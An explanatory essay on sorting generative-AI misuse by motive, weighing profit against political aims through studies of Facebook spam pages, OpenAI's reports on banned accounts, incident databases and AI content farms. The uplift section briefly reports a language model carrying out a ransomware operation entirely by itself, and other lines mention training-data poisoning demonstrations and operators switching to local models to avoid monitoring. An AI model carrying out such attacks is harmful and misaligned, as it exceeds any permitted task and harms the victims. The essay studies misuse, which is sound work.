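# Profit-motivated and ideologically motivated misuse of generative AI

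## What does it mean to sort AI misuse by motive?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. Some people misuse it to gain money or an audience, and others to change what people believe, how they vote or what a government does. Much of the research on AI image generators has dealt with political misuse. But DiResta and Goldstein (2024) pointed out in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* that spammers and scammers were already using the same generators to reach large audiences. Judging whether research has focused on the wrong kind of misuse requires telling the two kinds apart, which is difficult.

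Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a photograph that shows a candidate for mayor of his city in a clinic with a drip in her arm. He posts it on Facebook as an advertisement for a vitamin infusion that supposedly restored her energy, at $49 a course. The infusion does not exist, and buyers get nothing. Now suppose a supporter of her opponent makes the same picture with the same generator. He posts it on Facebook with a caption claiming that she is hiding a serious illness from voters, and he doesn't ask anyone for money.

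No one could tell the seller from the supporter by the picture alone or the name of the software alone. The same technique also serves different motives in real cases. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, a Google team's study of about 200 media reports, found AI impersonation of real people in 20 cases of opinion manipulation and 22 of fraud. Technique still gives some indication of motive, since mass-produced content appeared far more often in their money-making cases than in their political ones. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 specialists in child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. All five groups described the same advantages for attackers, mainly the ability to produce more with less skill.

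### What counts as misuse

Marchal and colleagues define misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI tools by individuals or organisations to help with or carry out actions that may cause harm. They exclude accidents and harm from a system's own faults, such as invented facts or biased output, with no identifiable person behind it. For example, a chatbot malfunctions if it gives a voter the wrong polling date, but someone who deliberately has it write a thousand messages with the wrong date is misusing it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, makes a similar distinction on the grounds that threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. An adversary may change their behaviour when engineers start looking for them, whereas a fault does not.

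Marchal and colleagues' definition also includes attacks on AI systems themselves, such as attempts to corrupt a model's training data. These matter little to a comparison of motives, because nearly all such attacks in their collection were research demonstrations.

The word "may" makes the definition wide. The definition requires a deliberate act but no wish to hurt anyone. Marchal and colleagues class profit-seeking and opinion manipulation as goals that are not inherently adversarial, though they class fraud as adversarial. A campaign that calls voters using a clone of its own candidate's voice, without telling them the voice is cloned, can therefore count as misuse even if it breaks no rule.

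### Two motives, and what fits neither

The division between profit and ideology is older than generative AI. *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) named two main motives for producing false news stories, "pecuniary" and "ideological". Applied to AI, profit-motivated misuse is meant to make money, either directly through fraud, extortion or sales, or by attracting a large audience that brings in advertising revenue or a platform's payments to creators. Ideologically motivated misuse is meant to change beliefs, votes, policy or who holds power.

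The label "ideological" is loose, and "political" would often be more exact. It covers work for a state's political ends, and states have many interests that don't come from an ideology. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a report by the company behind ChatGPT, describes earlier campaigns in which fake accounts attacked Lynas Rare Earths and two other mining companies that were planning production in North America. Outside analysts judged that the purpose was to damage competitors to China's dominance of the rare earths market. This industrial rivalry counts as ideological here only because the intended gain was a state's power over an industry.

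Clout means followers and visibility, sought for their own sake or to be turned into money later. DiResta and Goldstein group it with profit, describing the Facebook pages they studied as "seemingly motivated by profit or clout, not ideology". Marchal and colleagues give it a separate category, "reach", whose examples include two activist groups that recreated the voices of school-shooting victims to press Congress on gun violence. An audience can evidently serve profit or ideology, so clout is best left unclassified until the person who has it uses it.

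Harassment and sexual abuse fit these two motives less well. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate usually wants neither money nor political influence. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) separates the manipulation of political processes from gaining a personal advantage through fraud, blackmail and similar means, and it puts humiliating or sexual imagery in the second category. That category fits when someone sells the images or uses them for extortion, but not when the aim is humiliation or sexual gratification. Marchal and colleagues found that nonconsensual sexual images of adults served four different goals, most often sale and harassment. Harassment can also be political, as when state agents hound a dissident. When the motive is neither financial nor political, these abuses are a separate kind of misuse.

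One could instead sort misuse by target. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper about tracing AI agents to the people who run them, separates attacks on systems, individuals and collectives, among other categories. Harassment is easy to classify this way. But this approach groups romance scams with tormenting a former partner, and market manipulation with disinformation, although quite different measures might stop each of them.

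### Immediate aim, final aim and effect

Disputes about motive often conflate a person's immediate aim, their final aim, and who gets hurt. A page operator may want followers at first, but as a means to money or votes. DiResta and Goldstein could identify the final aim of some pages in their sample because post after post linked to the same outside website. Other pages seemed to be building an audience, but the researchers could not determine why.

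The immediate aim of misuse can be very different from its final aim. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a psychology experiment, asked people to assign blame in a fictional case where a man named Henry Brown tells an AI system to get money quickly by breaking into accounts at a bank. He wants the money to launch a political campaign. Sorting by immediate aim would make Brown a thief, even though his final aim is political. The distinction would matter to an election regulator but not to the bank's fraud department, which has to stop the same transfer either way. Other actors pursue money and politics at once, so even their final aim is hard to identify.

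The motive behind misuse is only loosely related to its effects. Allcott and Gentzkow describe teenagers in the Macedonian town of Veles who earned tens of thousands of dollars from false stories favouring both Trump and Clinton. An American, Paul Horner, wrote pro-Trump stories for profit while claiming to oppose Trump, but readers who believed them were still misled about politics. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) raises a similar concern about AI. It argues that when a long article costs almost nothing to produce, readers lose one of their cues for deciding what to trust, and it lists democracy among the things at risk from this and related changes. The paper calls its own account speculative, and it is, but the basic point does not depend on it. The seller's fake advertisement could lose the candidate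 votes even though the seller never thought about them, so counting only political actors would underestimate political harm.

### How investigators infer motive

Anyone who sorts misuse by motive has to infer the motive from indirect evidence. Marchal and colleagues inferred it from the context in press reports, which they call an "educated guess", and they recorded only one primary goal per case, even when a case had two. A company that runs a model can see more, including prompts and uploaded documents. OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned show how much one can infer from such evidence and where it can mislead, but they cover only the operators OpenAI caught and chose to write about.

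Links are the most accessible clue to motive. A page that repeatedly sends its followers to a shop or an ad-filled site is probably run for income. But a commercial look can also hide a political motive. OpenAI's report on the Chinese operations quotes no shop links, though it describes an internal work report that recommended using everyday personas, lifestyle content and paid Facebook advertising to build credible accounts for political messages.

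Requests for payment are stronger evidence of motive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia, that drew Indonesian men into a series of growing payments. The service's staff had ChatGPT write daily reports with a "kill" value for each target, which was the final sum they hoped to extract. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. These details leave little doubt that the immediate aim was money. But people are also paid for political work. The same report covers accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that spreads pro-Kremlin content. One user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell to clients, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. A price list shows that the seller wants to be paid, but it doesn't establish the buyer's motive.

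Working hours and language mostly indicate a user's location rather than motive. One group of accounts had ChatGPT draft emails that offered US officials and policy analysts paid consulting work in the name of a Hong Kong company. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone sent them. The users were active mainly during business hours in mainland China and typed in the simplified characters common there, and OpenAI suspected an attempt at recruitment by a foreign adversary. The hours alone could not have shown that, because a fraud operation may keep the same hours as a government ministry. The dating scam, for example, had supervisors, departments and performance tracking. Operators can also disguise the language they publish in. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes users who instructed ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian. That might fool a reader on social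 media, but not OpenAI, which could see the instruction.

Prompts are weak evidence of motive when the user has a reason to lie. *Magnet* (2026), a proposal for detecting misuse spread over many sessions, notes that a user can disguise a request by claiming to be a student with a class project. It proposes tracking what a user has gathered the means to do, whatever reason they give. It keeps intent as a separate signal, so that one false excuse does not defeat the whole check. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise favours patterns of behaviour over single exchanges. Users are probably more candid when they want a dull chore done, such as polishing a report for the boss, than when they expect a refusal.

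Those reports sometimes name a client, which is usually the closest investigators get to identifying a final aim. OpenAI concluded that one set of Chinese accounts probably belonged to a private technology company working for provincial governments. The employees may have wanted only their wages, even though their client had a political aim. Users in a second set wrote in the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. Work reports are also less reliable because their writers want to look busy and successful.

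Motive becomes even harder to identify as material spreads. Extremism specialists in Kelley and colleagues' workshops found it hard to tell a committed extremist from someone reposting a funny video, perhaps without understanding what it promotes.

### Threat models, risk and uplift

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do, whom they target and what would stop them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review commissioned by the UK government, lists threat modelling among the main practices of risk management, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. For the seller of infusions, the model would include a payment account, an advertising account and a willingness to take money from anyone. For the supporter, it would include one city's voters and a date after which the picture is useless to him. *Data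 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes threat-model tables for computer security that match each type of attacker with a motive and the most important defences. For attackers who use AI, it lists the motive as "Whatever the operator's is".

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. ASIS International, a body for security professionals, quotes the same International AI Safety Report as saying that managing risk requires understanding both. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them. By that measure, a 1% chance of harming 10,000 people is the same risk as a certainty of harming 100, although many people would not consider the two equally bad.

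Assessing AI's role also requires estimating uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than he could without it. If the seller could have made his picture just as well in an ordinary photo editor, AI gave him almost no uplift, even though his victims' losses are real. Drawing on abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) finds that attackers mostly use language models to speed up work they already did, and rarely to carry out new kinds of attack. It also records an exception from July 2026, when a language model carried out a ransomware operation entirely by itself.

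It is hard to measure uplift from a single case. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user evidently did not need ChatGPT's help with the plan. Other AI models may still have provided uplift, because the user also described operations that used locally run Chinese models.

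Motive might matter to a threat model because it affects what would make an attacker give up. The seller has good reason to quit, or switch to another face, once the picture stops making money. The supporter may carry on at a loss until election day. Motive might also affect risk. A profitable fraud can finance the next attempt, which makes further fraud more likely. The severity also differs in kind, because a bank can refund $49 but a city will seldom rerun an election.

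## Has research paid too much attention to political deception?

DiResta and Goldstein did not ask researchers to leave politics alone. They called the political misuse of image generators "worthy of study" and said the same of deceptive uses outside politics. Their argument has four premises:

1. Much of the research on harm from generative AI is theoretical or comes from laboratory experiments, and it concentrates on political speech.
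2. People who want money or an audience already misuse the tools on a large scale.
3. Spammers and scammers adopt new techniques early, so their methods often preview those of political manipulators.
4. Knowing how people actually misuse a tool should shape risk analysis and countermeasures.

If profit-seekers adopt generative AI before political actors do, spam can give early warning of how it might be used in elections, so even someone who cares only about elections has reason to study spam. If they don't, the case for studying profit-seekers depends entirely on the harm they cause directly.

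### How political was the research?

DiResta and Goldstein supported their description of the research with examples rather than a count of studies. Their examples are more varied than the description suggests, since they include work on phishing messages and on instructions for biological weapons.

Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) came closer to a count in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They reviewed 86 journal articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 about harm to the "information environment", roughly the channels through which people get and share information. Just over a third expressed a fear that generative AI would undermine democratic decision-making. Slightly more than a fifth raised the fear that it would help people expand influence operations, which are coordinated efforts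 to sway an audience while hiding who is behind them. Similar shares raised fears about its use for persuasion or about a loss of trust in institutions.

Politics was clearly the leading theme in this sample, but it is hard to say by how much because one paper can express several fears. Together, these four fears could cover anywhere from little more than a third of the sample, if the same papers expressed all of them, to nearly all of it, if no paper expressed more than one.

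The Carnegie review's choice of papers also favoured politics. Papers about the information environment are likely to mention elections, whereas papers on banking fraud probably seldom do. The review therefore can't show how research on AI misuse as a whole was divided between politics and money. It also isn't a fully independent check, because Goldstein is one of its listed contributors.

The review gives much stronger support to the complaint that research was theoretical. Only nine of the 86 papers claimed to measure an impact. All nine were one-off laboratory studies that tested, for example, whether people could tell AI-generated content from human work, or whether seeing it affected their memory. Two more papers suggested ways to measure effects on a whole society, and the other 75 did neither.

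Some of that gap exists because political misuse is harder to measure than fraud. Lai and colleagues point out that online scams are illegal and cost their victims money, so people were tracking them before generative AI existed. Researchers can compare losses from before and after its arrival, but they have no such baseline for influence operations. Research on political misuse would therefore look more speculative than research on fraud even if researchers put equal effort into measuring both.

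Priorities also depend on who is asked. Lai and colleagues asked 16 workshop participants, some of whom investigate AI abuse for a living, what they feared. Elections were one of seven areas of concern that emerged, and the others included scams, child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images. Lai and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on crime may reflect the participants' own work.

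No one appears to have published a comparable count of papers for 2025 or 2026. There is newer research on profit-motivated misuse, such as *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), which deals with misuse over several exchanges with a model. But individual examples cannot show whether the balance has changed.

### Was the public debate skewed too?

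Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that predictions of AI-driven electoral chaos went far beyond the evidence. Their essay, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, cites a survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion.

The elections of 2024 produced much less deceptive AI content than such fears implied. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections. These figures are probably too low, because they include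 only content that someone recognised as AI-generated, but they would have to be too low by a very large factor to match the predictions.

Simon and Altay offer several explanations for the alarm. AI companies benefit from claims that their products are powerful, including claims that they are dangerously persuasive. Researchers and commentators who make bold predictions get more coverage and funding than cautious ones. Computer scientists dominated the debate, although they are not necessarily the best judges of a technology's effects on society. Politicians wanted to be seen acting, and many people reasonably thought that rules would be easier to set before the technology became entrenched. Others had seen digital tools damage politics in their own countries. These explanations are plausible, but Simon and Altay do not measure how much each contributed.

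In a collection of about 1,500 English-language news sources, the share of stories containing the words "AI", "elections" and "threat" rose after 2022 but had recently declined by May 2025. This is evidence of journalists' interests, and only indirect evidence of researchers' interests.

The quiet elections of 2024 don't prove that the earlier research was a mistake. Researchers had to choose their subjects before anyone knew what would happen, and a threat that doesn't appear in one year may appear later with better tools. Simon and Altay themselves say much better data are needed. They think the current evidence rules out strong effects on elections but not subtle ones.

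Their essay also supports only half of DiResta and Goldstein's complaint. The neglected problems it emphasises are mainly the harassment of women and minorities and older threats to democracy, such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials. A foundation that accepted the whole argument could move its money from election deepfakes to protecting poll workers and still fund no research on fraud.

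The focus on deception may have distorted even the study of politics. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, because this reduced their legal and reputational risks. A researcher looking only for convincing fakes would miss most of that activity.

### Were profit-seekers already the larger group?

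DiResta and Goldstein's second premise requires only that profit-seekers were misusing the tools on a large scale, and their study of Facebook pages with large followings is evidence of that. But the case that research had its priorities wrong would be stronger with a comparison of the two motives within a single dataset. Marchal and colleagues collected one that covers almost exactly the period before DiResta and Goldstein's article.

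The researchers used a commercial monitoring tool to search millions of sources, including news sites, blogs, X and Reddit, for possible abuse of generative AI. They also searched by hand for articles published between January 2023 and early March 2024, pairing the names of AI tools with words such as "victim", "fake" and "manipulate". After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases. Two of the researchers independently identified the tactics in each report, such as impersonating a real person or falsifying evidence, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. When a report gave enough information, they also recorded the main goal of the misuse.

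Their most quoted result is that opinion manipulation was the most common goal. It was, but only because they divided money-making into two categories. "Monetization and profit" covers such things as content farms, which mass-produce cheap articles or books, and the sale of fake sexual images. "Scam and fraud" covers fake celebrity endorsements of investments, cloned voices of relatives in distress and similar deceptions. Adding the two together reverses the order:

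| Goal | Tactic counts | Share of all 249 | Share without research demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | 66 | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Monetisation and profit | 51 | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Scam and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | 21.2% |
| *Both money categories* | *96* | *38.6%* | *45.3%* |
| Research demonstrations | 37 | 14.9% | – |
| All other goals | 50 | 20.1% | 23.6% |

The last column leaves out the 37 counts in which people were testing or demonstrating weaknesses, which reduces the total from 249 to 212. Those counts are not evidence about the motives of people who want money or political influence.

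Money still leads politics under some changes to the grouping. Counting reach, extremism, hate and civil unrest as political would raise the political total from 66 to 82, still below the money total of 96. Leaving out the sexual images that people sold or used in scams would lower the money total to 81, still above 66. But making both changes would put politics ahead by one, 82 to 81.

A more serious problem is that the table counts tactics, although Marchal and colleagues' text describes the shares as shares of "reported cases". A campaign that invents fake supporters and then posts in bulk under their names adds two to the political total, while a fraudster who clones one voice adds one to the fraud total. The table does not show how many cases had each goal. If money-making cases averaged 1.5 tactics each and political cases only one, the counts of 96 and 66 would represent 64 and 66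 cases, and money-making cases would no longer outnumber political ones.

The sample is also made up of press reports, and Marchal and colleagues warn that news outlets favour sensational incidents. A faked recording of a party leader is news almost anywhere, but an online shop that sells nonexistent goods may not be news even locally. Journalists also like novelty, so the first deepfake robocall in an election will get more coverage than the next hundred scam calls in which a cloned voice asks for bail money. If press coverage favours politics in this way, the true share of profit-motivated misuse was probably higher than 45%.

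Other biases are harder to predict. The researchers' search words included "harass" and "manipulate" but neither "fraud" nor "scam", so they may have missed some financial cases, although words like "victim" and "fake" would have found many. Competent covert political operations never reach the newspapers. Marchal and colleagues also note that companies may not disclose attacks, and they recommend a system for pooling anonymised reports like the one airlines use for safety data.

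Even with these weaknesses, the dataset makes it hard to argue that political misuse was far more common than profit-motivated misuse in 2023 and early 2024. It cannot establish the exact ratio, and its cases end in March 2024, so it doesn't show how common each kind is now.

### What do newer counts add?

The largest newer source is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms from AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project, sorts the database's entries by type of risk in its *AI Incident Tracker*, which lists 426 incidents involving malicious actors. Of these, 329 (77%) fall under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", and the other 97 involve political disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks or weapons. An earlier tally on the database's own site had 193 incidents in the fraud category and 84 in the category for disinformation, surveillance and influence.

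Fraud also seems to make up a growing share of all incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the fraud category's share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Simon Mylius, a researcher who works on the classification, calculated that fraud was the largest category in 11 of 12 consecutive months, the Irish Examiner reported.

But this category is a poor measure of profit-motivated misuse, because it also includes plagiarism and humiliating or sexual imagery. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews used a narrower definition and found that 132 of 346 AI incidents in 2025 (38%) were fraud, though the total also includes accidents and malfunctions.

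The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to sort incidents. It says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but it describes the resulting patterns as only indicative, partly because people report incidents voluntarily.

Entries in the AI Incident Database also vary widely in how much harm they cover. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 108 additions to the database between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that impersonation for profit was the most common theme. One entry covers fake investment advertisements that reportedly took 500 million kronor from 5,000 Swedes, while another covers a single altered image of a Taiwanese politician posing with a Chinese flag. Five scams using Elon Musk's name or face each have their own entry, and some of these cover a single couple's losses. The database's editors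 acknowledge that one entry may stand for thousands of separate harms, as with a transnational fraud ring. A motive's share of entries is therefore not a measure of its share of victims or losses.

Inclusion rules also affect how much political material a dataset contains. Atherton says that the database does not generally include political satire, so it leaves out much political use of AI by design. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) covers 112 examples of AI-generated disinformation, of which 71 (63%) concern politics. The most common format was a fake video or recording of a prominent politician announcing a policy that did not exist. A search for disinformation will naturally find a higher share of political cases than a search for AI harms of every kind. Neither dataset's breakdown is an estimate of how AI misuse in general divides by motive.

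Press interest also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) grouped media reports into 14 themes and found that some were gaining coverage, some were losing it and others came and went. If fraud makes up a growing share of an archive of media reports, the cause could therefore be more fraud, more interest from reporters, or both.

Victims' complaints provide evidence that doesn't depend on press coverage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites the FBI's 2025 figures, which include about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. That is 23 times the number of cases Marchal and colleagues had, and it covers only one type of fraud in one year. Some of those victims may have been wrong about the use of AI. Many others never complain, and the *International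 AI Safety Report 2026* notes that embarrassment or fear of further harm makes people reluctant to report.

Even perfect complaint data would not settle how fraud compares with political deception. People who lose their savings usually find out eventually and know roughly how much they lost. Voters who believed a fake video may never learn that it was fake, and have no obvious place to report it if they do. Fraud will therefore look larger in complaints than in the press, even if the actual amount of each kind of misuse stays the same.

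### Why threat reports cannot fill the gap

Counting the cases in AI companies' reports on banned accounts, such as OpenAI's, is not a reliable way to measure how common each motive is.

The number of political cases in a company's report is a poor guide to how common political misuse is, because companies choose which cases to describe. Suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts for fraud and 50 for political manipulation in the same quarter. Most of the frauds follow the same few scripts, so its investigators write up only ten that show something new, along with ten of the political operations. Half of the published cases are then political, although political manipulation accounted for only about 1% of the bans. Nothing in the report is false, but a reader who estimated the political share by counting cases would get a figure about fifty times too high.

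The bans are also a selective sample of misuse. A team that hires specialists in Russian propaganda will probably find more of it. Careful operators may escape notice or switch to a model that runs on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a longer report.

Lai and colleagues similarly criticize research on influence operations, describing most of it as "unsystematized case studies". They call for analysis across many cases and over long periods, so that researchers have a baseline for measuring change. One of the group, Ben Nimmo, investigates threats at OpenAI but contributed to the paper in a personal capacity.

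Companies could make their reports more useful for this purpose by publishing the total number of bans for each type of misuse and explaining how they searched for it. Reviewing randomly chosen accounts would be better, because the results would not depend on what investigators already suspected. Neither method would show what happens on other companies' models. Until such figures exist, threat reports are best used as evidence that a type of misuse occurs and of how the people behind it work.

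### Do scammers adopt new techniques first?

DiResta and Goldstein explain early adoption by how slowly platforms respond. When a new technology makes an attention-grabbing trick possible, platforms need months or years to notice the trick and ban it, and anyone who acts quickly can make money in the meantime. A spammer who waits loses income every day, whereas a political operator may not need the trick until the next election.

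DiResta and Goldstein's best-known example is the Macedonian teenagers of 2016, whose false political stories were promoted by Facebook's recommendation and trending systems. This is weak evidence that profit-seekers adopt new methods first, because the article does not show that political operators took up the same method later.

A proper test would compare the dates on which each group first used a technique. Marchal and colleagues do not report this comparison, and both groups were already using most of the common tactics during the 15-month study period. They note that states commonly use content farms, which others use to earn advertising revenue. This would fit the theory if the states had copied the spammers, but both could have thought of cheap mass production independently.

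At least one political party adopted deepfakes early. Atherton's list includes an incident from February 2020, when India's ruling party, the BJP, used deepfake videos of one of its politicians to reach Haryanvi speakers before an election in Delhi. This was years before AI-generated investment advertisements became common in the database. The incident shows that politicians don't always adopt the technology after scammers do, though it doesn't prove that politicians were first.

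The theory is more convincing for deception than for AI use in general. A candidate whose campaign publishes a realistic fake may face a lawsuit or a scandal, the kind of risk that led the creators in *Generative Propaganda* to use AI openly. A scammer working under a false name has much less to lose. But covert political operators are in a similar position, so one would expect them to be quick as well.

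Success in commercial fraud is also a poor guide to success in political persuasion. A fraud can be profitable if one viewer in ten thousand pays, but a campaign usually has to persuade far more people than that, and most of them already have firm opinions. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in US general elections. Those experiments came before modern chatbots, which can be persuasive in conversation. By watching spammers, election officials can probably still learn which techniques are cheap and available, and how platforms respond to them.

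### From evidence to research priorities

DiResta and Goldstein suggest that studies of how people actually use generative AI could identify which applications most need better detection and public education. For example, a platform that knows its users are losing money to fake celebrity endorsements can address those before attacks that no one has attempted.

Even if profit-motivated misuse is more common, frequency may not be the right basis for setting research priorities, because a rare event can be very harmful. The value of further research also depends on what is already known. Police forces and banks were recording fraud losses long before generative AI, so fraud researchers can often build on their figures, while researchers studying influence operations have much less to start from. One careful measurement of political misuse might therefore add more to knowledge than another study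 of investment scams, even if the scams do more damage.

This weakens the case for simply moving researchers from politics to fraud. But 75 papers in the Carnegie review neither measured an impact nor suggested how to measure one across a society. On the available evidence, this lack of measurement is a better-documented fault of the research than its interest in politics.

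## How do spammers turn AI-generated content into money?

Spammers use AI-generated content to attract attention, which they sell. An operator makes pictures, articles, videos or songs for almost nothing and relies on a platform's recommendation system to show them to strangers. The money comes from advertisers, the platform itself or someone who wants the audience. Most people who see the content lose only a little time, so they have no reason to complain to the police or a bank.

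### The Facebook study

DiResta and Goldstein examined 125 Facebook Pages, the public profiles that businesses, bands and clubs use. Each had posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Houses and cabins were a theme on 43 of the Pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13. The captions often asked for sympathy or praise. A picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, had the caption "Made it with my own hands!" and received 209,000 reactions.

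The researchers found the Pages by hand. They searched for captions that many Pages had copied, looked for signs that Pages were working together, and followed up complaints from other users. They also noted what Facebook recommended to them. To decide whether images came from a generator, they looked for mistakes, such as a person with three hands, and for long runs of pictures in the same style. They then sorted the Pages into three categories:

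- **Spam:** the Page posted low-effort content very often, and either used clickbait to send people to an outside website or gained followers in a way that looked fake.
- **Scam:** the operator had stolen, bought or traded for control of the Page, gave a false name or address, or sold fake products.
- **Other creators:** the Page posted AI-generated images very often without saying so, but the researchers had no clear evidence of manipulation.

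This scam category is broader than the usual meaning of "scam". It includes someone who steals a church's Page and fills it with pictures of cabins, even if no follower loses money. The study doesn't report how many Pages fell into each category, so it's unclear whether spam or scams were more common.

The Pages had a median of 81,000 followers in April 2024, and a few very big Pages pulled the mean up to 146,681. Together they had about 18 million followers, although some people probably followed several Pages and some followers were fake. Facebook published view counts only for its 20 most viewed posts each quarter. One of those posts in the third quarter of 2023 was an AI-generated picture of a kitchen, with 40 million views and 1.9 million reactions.

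AI-generated images also reached people who didn't follow the Pages that posted them. Between the second quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023, posts that Facebook recommended from sources a user had no connection to rose from 8% to 24% of views in its Feed. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that this helped the images spread, because the Feed seems to show people more of whatever gets a reaction. The change made it easier for any Page to reach strangers, but the percentages cover recommended posts of every kind, so they don't measure how much of the extra traffic went to AI-generated images.

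Some operators took over an existing audience instead of building one. Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names, and the old name often referred to an unrelated subject. One Page had belonged to a touring band with about 9,400 followers. In late December 2023 it became "Life Nature" and started posting AI-generated images. It gained nearly 330,000 followers within about a week. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked the Page. Other Pages had belonged to a windmill seller and a church in Georgia.

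A Page with many followers is valuable to buyers because it looks credible and already has an audience. However, selling Pages is the least documented source of income. The study records Pages that changed hands or purpose, but no sale prices.

DiResta and Goldstein acknowledge the study's limits. They chose the Pages by hand, so the sample can't show how common such Pages were on Facebook. The sample favours careless operators who left obvious mistakes in their pictures, and nearly all the captions were in English. The researchers interviewed no operators, so they could only infer motives. Image generators have also improved since early 2024, so a search for extra hands would now catch fewer Pages. The study is good evidence that spammers could reach very large audiences with free or nearly free pictures, which is enough to support the researchers' argument about research priorities, but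 it contains no figures for what the spammers earned.

### Advertising on outside websites

Spam Pages typically posted a picture and put a link in the first comment. One group of Pages used pictures of tiny homes to direct people to a site that supposedly explained how to build them. Others linked to content farms full of advertisements, and some of these sites seemed to consist mainly of AI-written text. The owner of such a site usually earns a small amount each time an advertisement appears on a visitor's screen.

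Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), who work for DoubleVerify, a company that checks online advertising, describe in *DV Exclusive* a network of more than 200 websites that looked like unrelated lifestyle blogs but carried the same AI-generated articles. The operators had mistakenly left their production system readable in the websites' code, which revealed what the articles cost to make. The system generated slideshows at about 4 cents a slide, so even the longest, at 56 slides, cost less than $2.25. Each slide could hold eight advertisements, so the longest articles had room for 448.

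If advertisers pay $1 for every thousand ads shown, the operator needs to show 2,240 ads to recover the cost of a 56-slide article. Five people who click through to the end would be enough, but most readers will give up early, and the operator may have to pay to attract them. The network produced tens of millions of ad impressions. At the same assumed price, every ten million would bring in $10,000, which is not much for 200 websites unless they cost almost nothing to run.

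Counts of AI-written news sites vary with the definition. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, includes a site only if a substantial portion of its content comes from AI, people barely supervise it, it looks like ordinary journalism and it doesn't clearly disclose the AI. NewsGuard counted 3,006 such sites in 16 languages in March 2026 (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*) and 3,749 by July (Jordaan, 2026, *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*). NewsGuard (2026) says that these sites aim either to earn advertising revenue or to spread propaganda.

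Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist and the main subject of Jordaan's article, has found 15,000 such sites in French alone. He looks for journalists who don't exist, impossible publishing rates and advertising accounts that many sites share. His total suggests that NewsGuard's is far too low as an estimate of all AI-written news sites. But fewer than 300 operators launched more than three-quarters of the French sites, so the number of sites overstates the number of people involved. Most of the operators specialise in search engine optimisation, which means getting websites to appear high in search results.

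According to Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites warns UK could be next*, these specialists earn money in two main ways. One is to sell links to companies that want their pages to rank higher, since search engines treat a link from another site as a sign of quality. The other is to get articles into Google Discover, a feed of recommended stories, and collect advertising revenue from the visitors. Manach says that Discover earned some sites hundreds or thousands of dollars a day, and that two operators made more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site. In his view, Google's system wrongly counted the time people spent checking one deceptive article's claims and writing complaints as a sign of interest.

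The business also seems to be growing. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) uses DoubleVerify's data to report that the number of "slop" sites, which carry low-quality AI-generated content, rose more than fivefold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Traffic to them quadrupled. Requests for advertisements from their pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September, though each request only offers a space for an advertisement, and advertisers don't fill every one. DoubleVerify sells software that keeps advertisements off such sites, so it benefits from alarming figures. Some of the growth may also come from better detection.

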